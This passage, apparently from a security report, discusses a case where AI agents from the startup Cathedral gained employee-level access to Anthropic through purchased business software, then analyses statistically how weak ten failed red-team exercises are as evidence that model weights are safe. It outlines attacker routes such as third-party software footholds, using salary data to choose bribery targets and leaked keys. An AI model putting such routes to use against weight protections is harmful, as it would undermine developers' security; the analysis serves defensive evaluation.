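Each company has an interest in its own interpretation. Cathedral sells AI-driven security for military use, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders, a former Pentagon chief data officer, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone, according to Europa Press'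 *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026).

### What the case says about paths to the weights

Cathedral showed that an outsider could get some of the access of an Anthropic employee through purchased business software. This route doesn't clearly fit any of the four entry vectors in Anthropic's 2025 list, which mentions "third-party services" only as a way out. Anthropic may well have covered the route in its unpublished threat model. If it hadn't, this finding should lead to a new vector.

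The information could also help with later steps. Salary records could help an attacker choose whom to bribe, and internal messages can reveal who works on which system or contain a forgotten key. It is not public whether these messages did.

None of this shows whether a path to the weights existed. No published account reports that Cathedral tried to reach them, or says how long its agents had before Anthropic shut them out. If the agents never tried, they didn't test two-party control or the egress limit, so those controls can't be said to have held. A planned exercise could have tested them by continuing from the same foothold towards a stand-in file for the weights.

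The risk to algorithmic insights is more worrying, because a software vendor may store meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models on its own servers.

### What ten clean results are worth

Suppose that a red team fails to reach the weights ten times in a row. If each exercise has the same chance *p* of success, and the exercises are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that the failures can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

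*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Exercises without a success | Success rates not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 78% |
| 3 | Up to 63% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

The true rate may be far below these limits. But a system that one team in four could breach would still pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time. A firm tested once every three years, like the European banks, would need 30 years to complete ten tests.

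### Why real exercises are weaker evidence

The formula assumes that the exercises are independent, but in practice they rarely are. If one firm runs all ten with the same staff and favourite techniques, it may miss the same route every time. AI agents could make 299 exercises affordable, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same routes.

Exercises that start outside also provide little evidence about the controls nearest the weights. If only two of ten teams get in, just those two test the inner controls, and if both then fail, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. A developer can get more evidence for the same money by starting some teams on a server close to the weights.

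Red teams also have less time than attackers. Four people working for four weeks put in about four person-months, against roughly 60 for an OC3 operation. Suppose, again for illustration, that an intruder has a 5% chance of success in each four-week period. A company that ran ten four-week exercises would have about a 60% chance of passing them all. An attacker who kept going for a year would have 13 such periods and a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

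Exercise results also go out of date as the system changes. If a developer rebuilds its network after the seventh exercise, only the last three describe the current network, and the limit goes back up from 26% to 63%. The rules of an exercise also exclude some of the attacks in the threat model. A team that may not threaten or bribe anyone can't show how staff would respond to a threat or a bribe, even if it repeatedly fails to get in.

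The result of a red-team exercise can also depend on when the team stops. Cathedral's researchers spent days attacking Anthropic's own software and made no progress. If their budget had run out then, they would have reported finding no way in, even though the route through the business software was still open.
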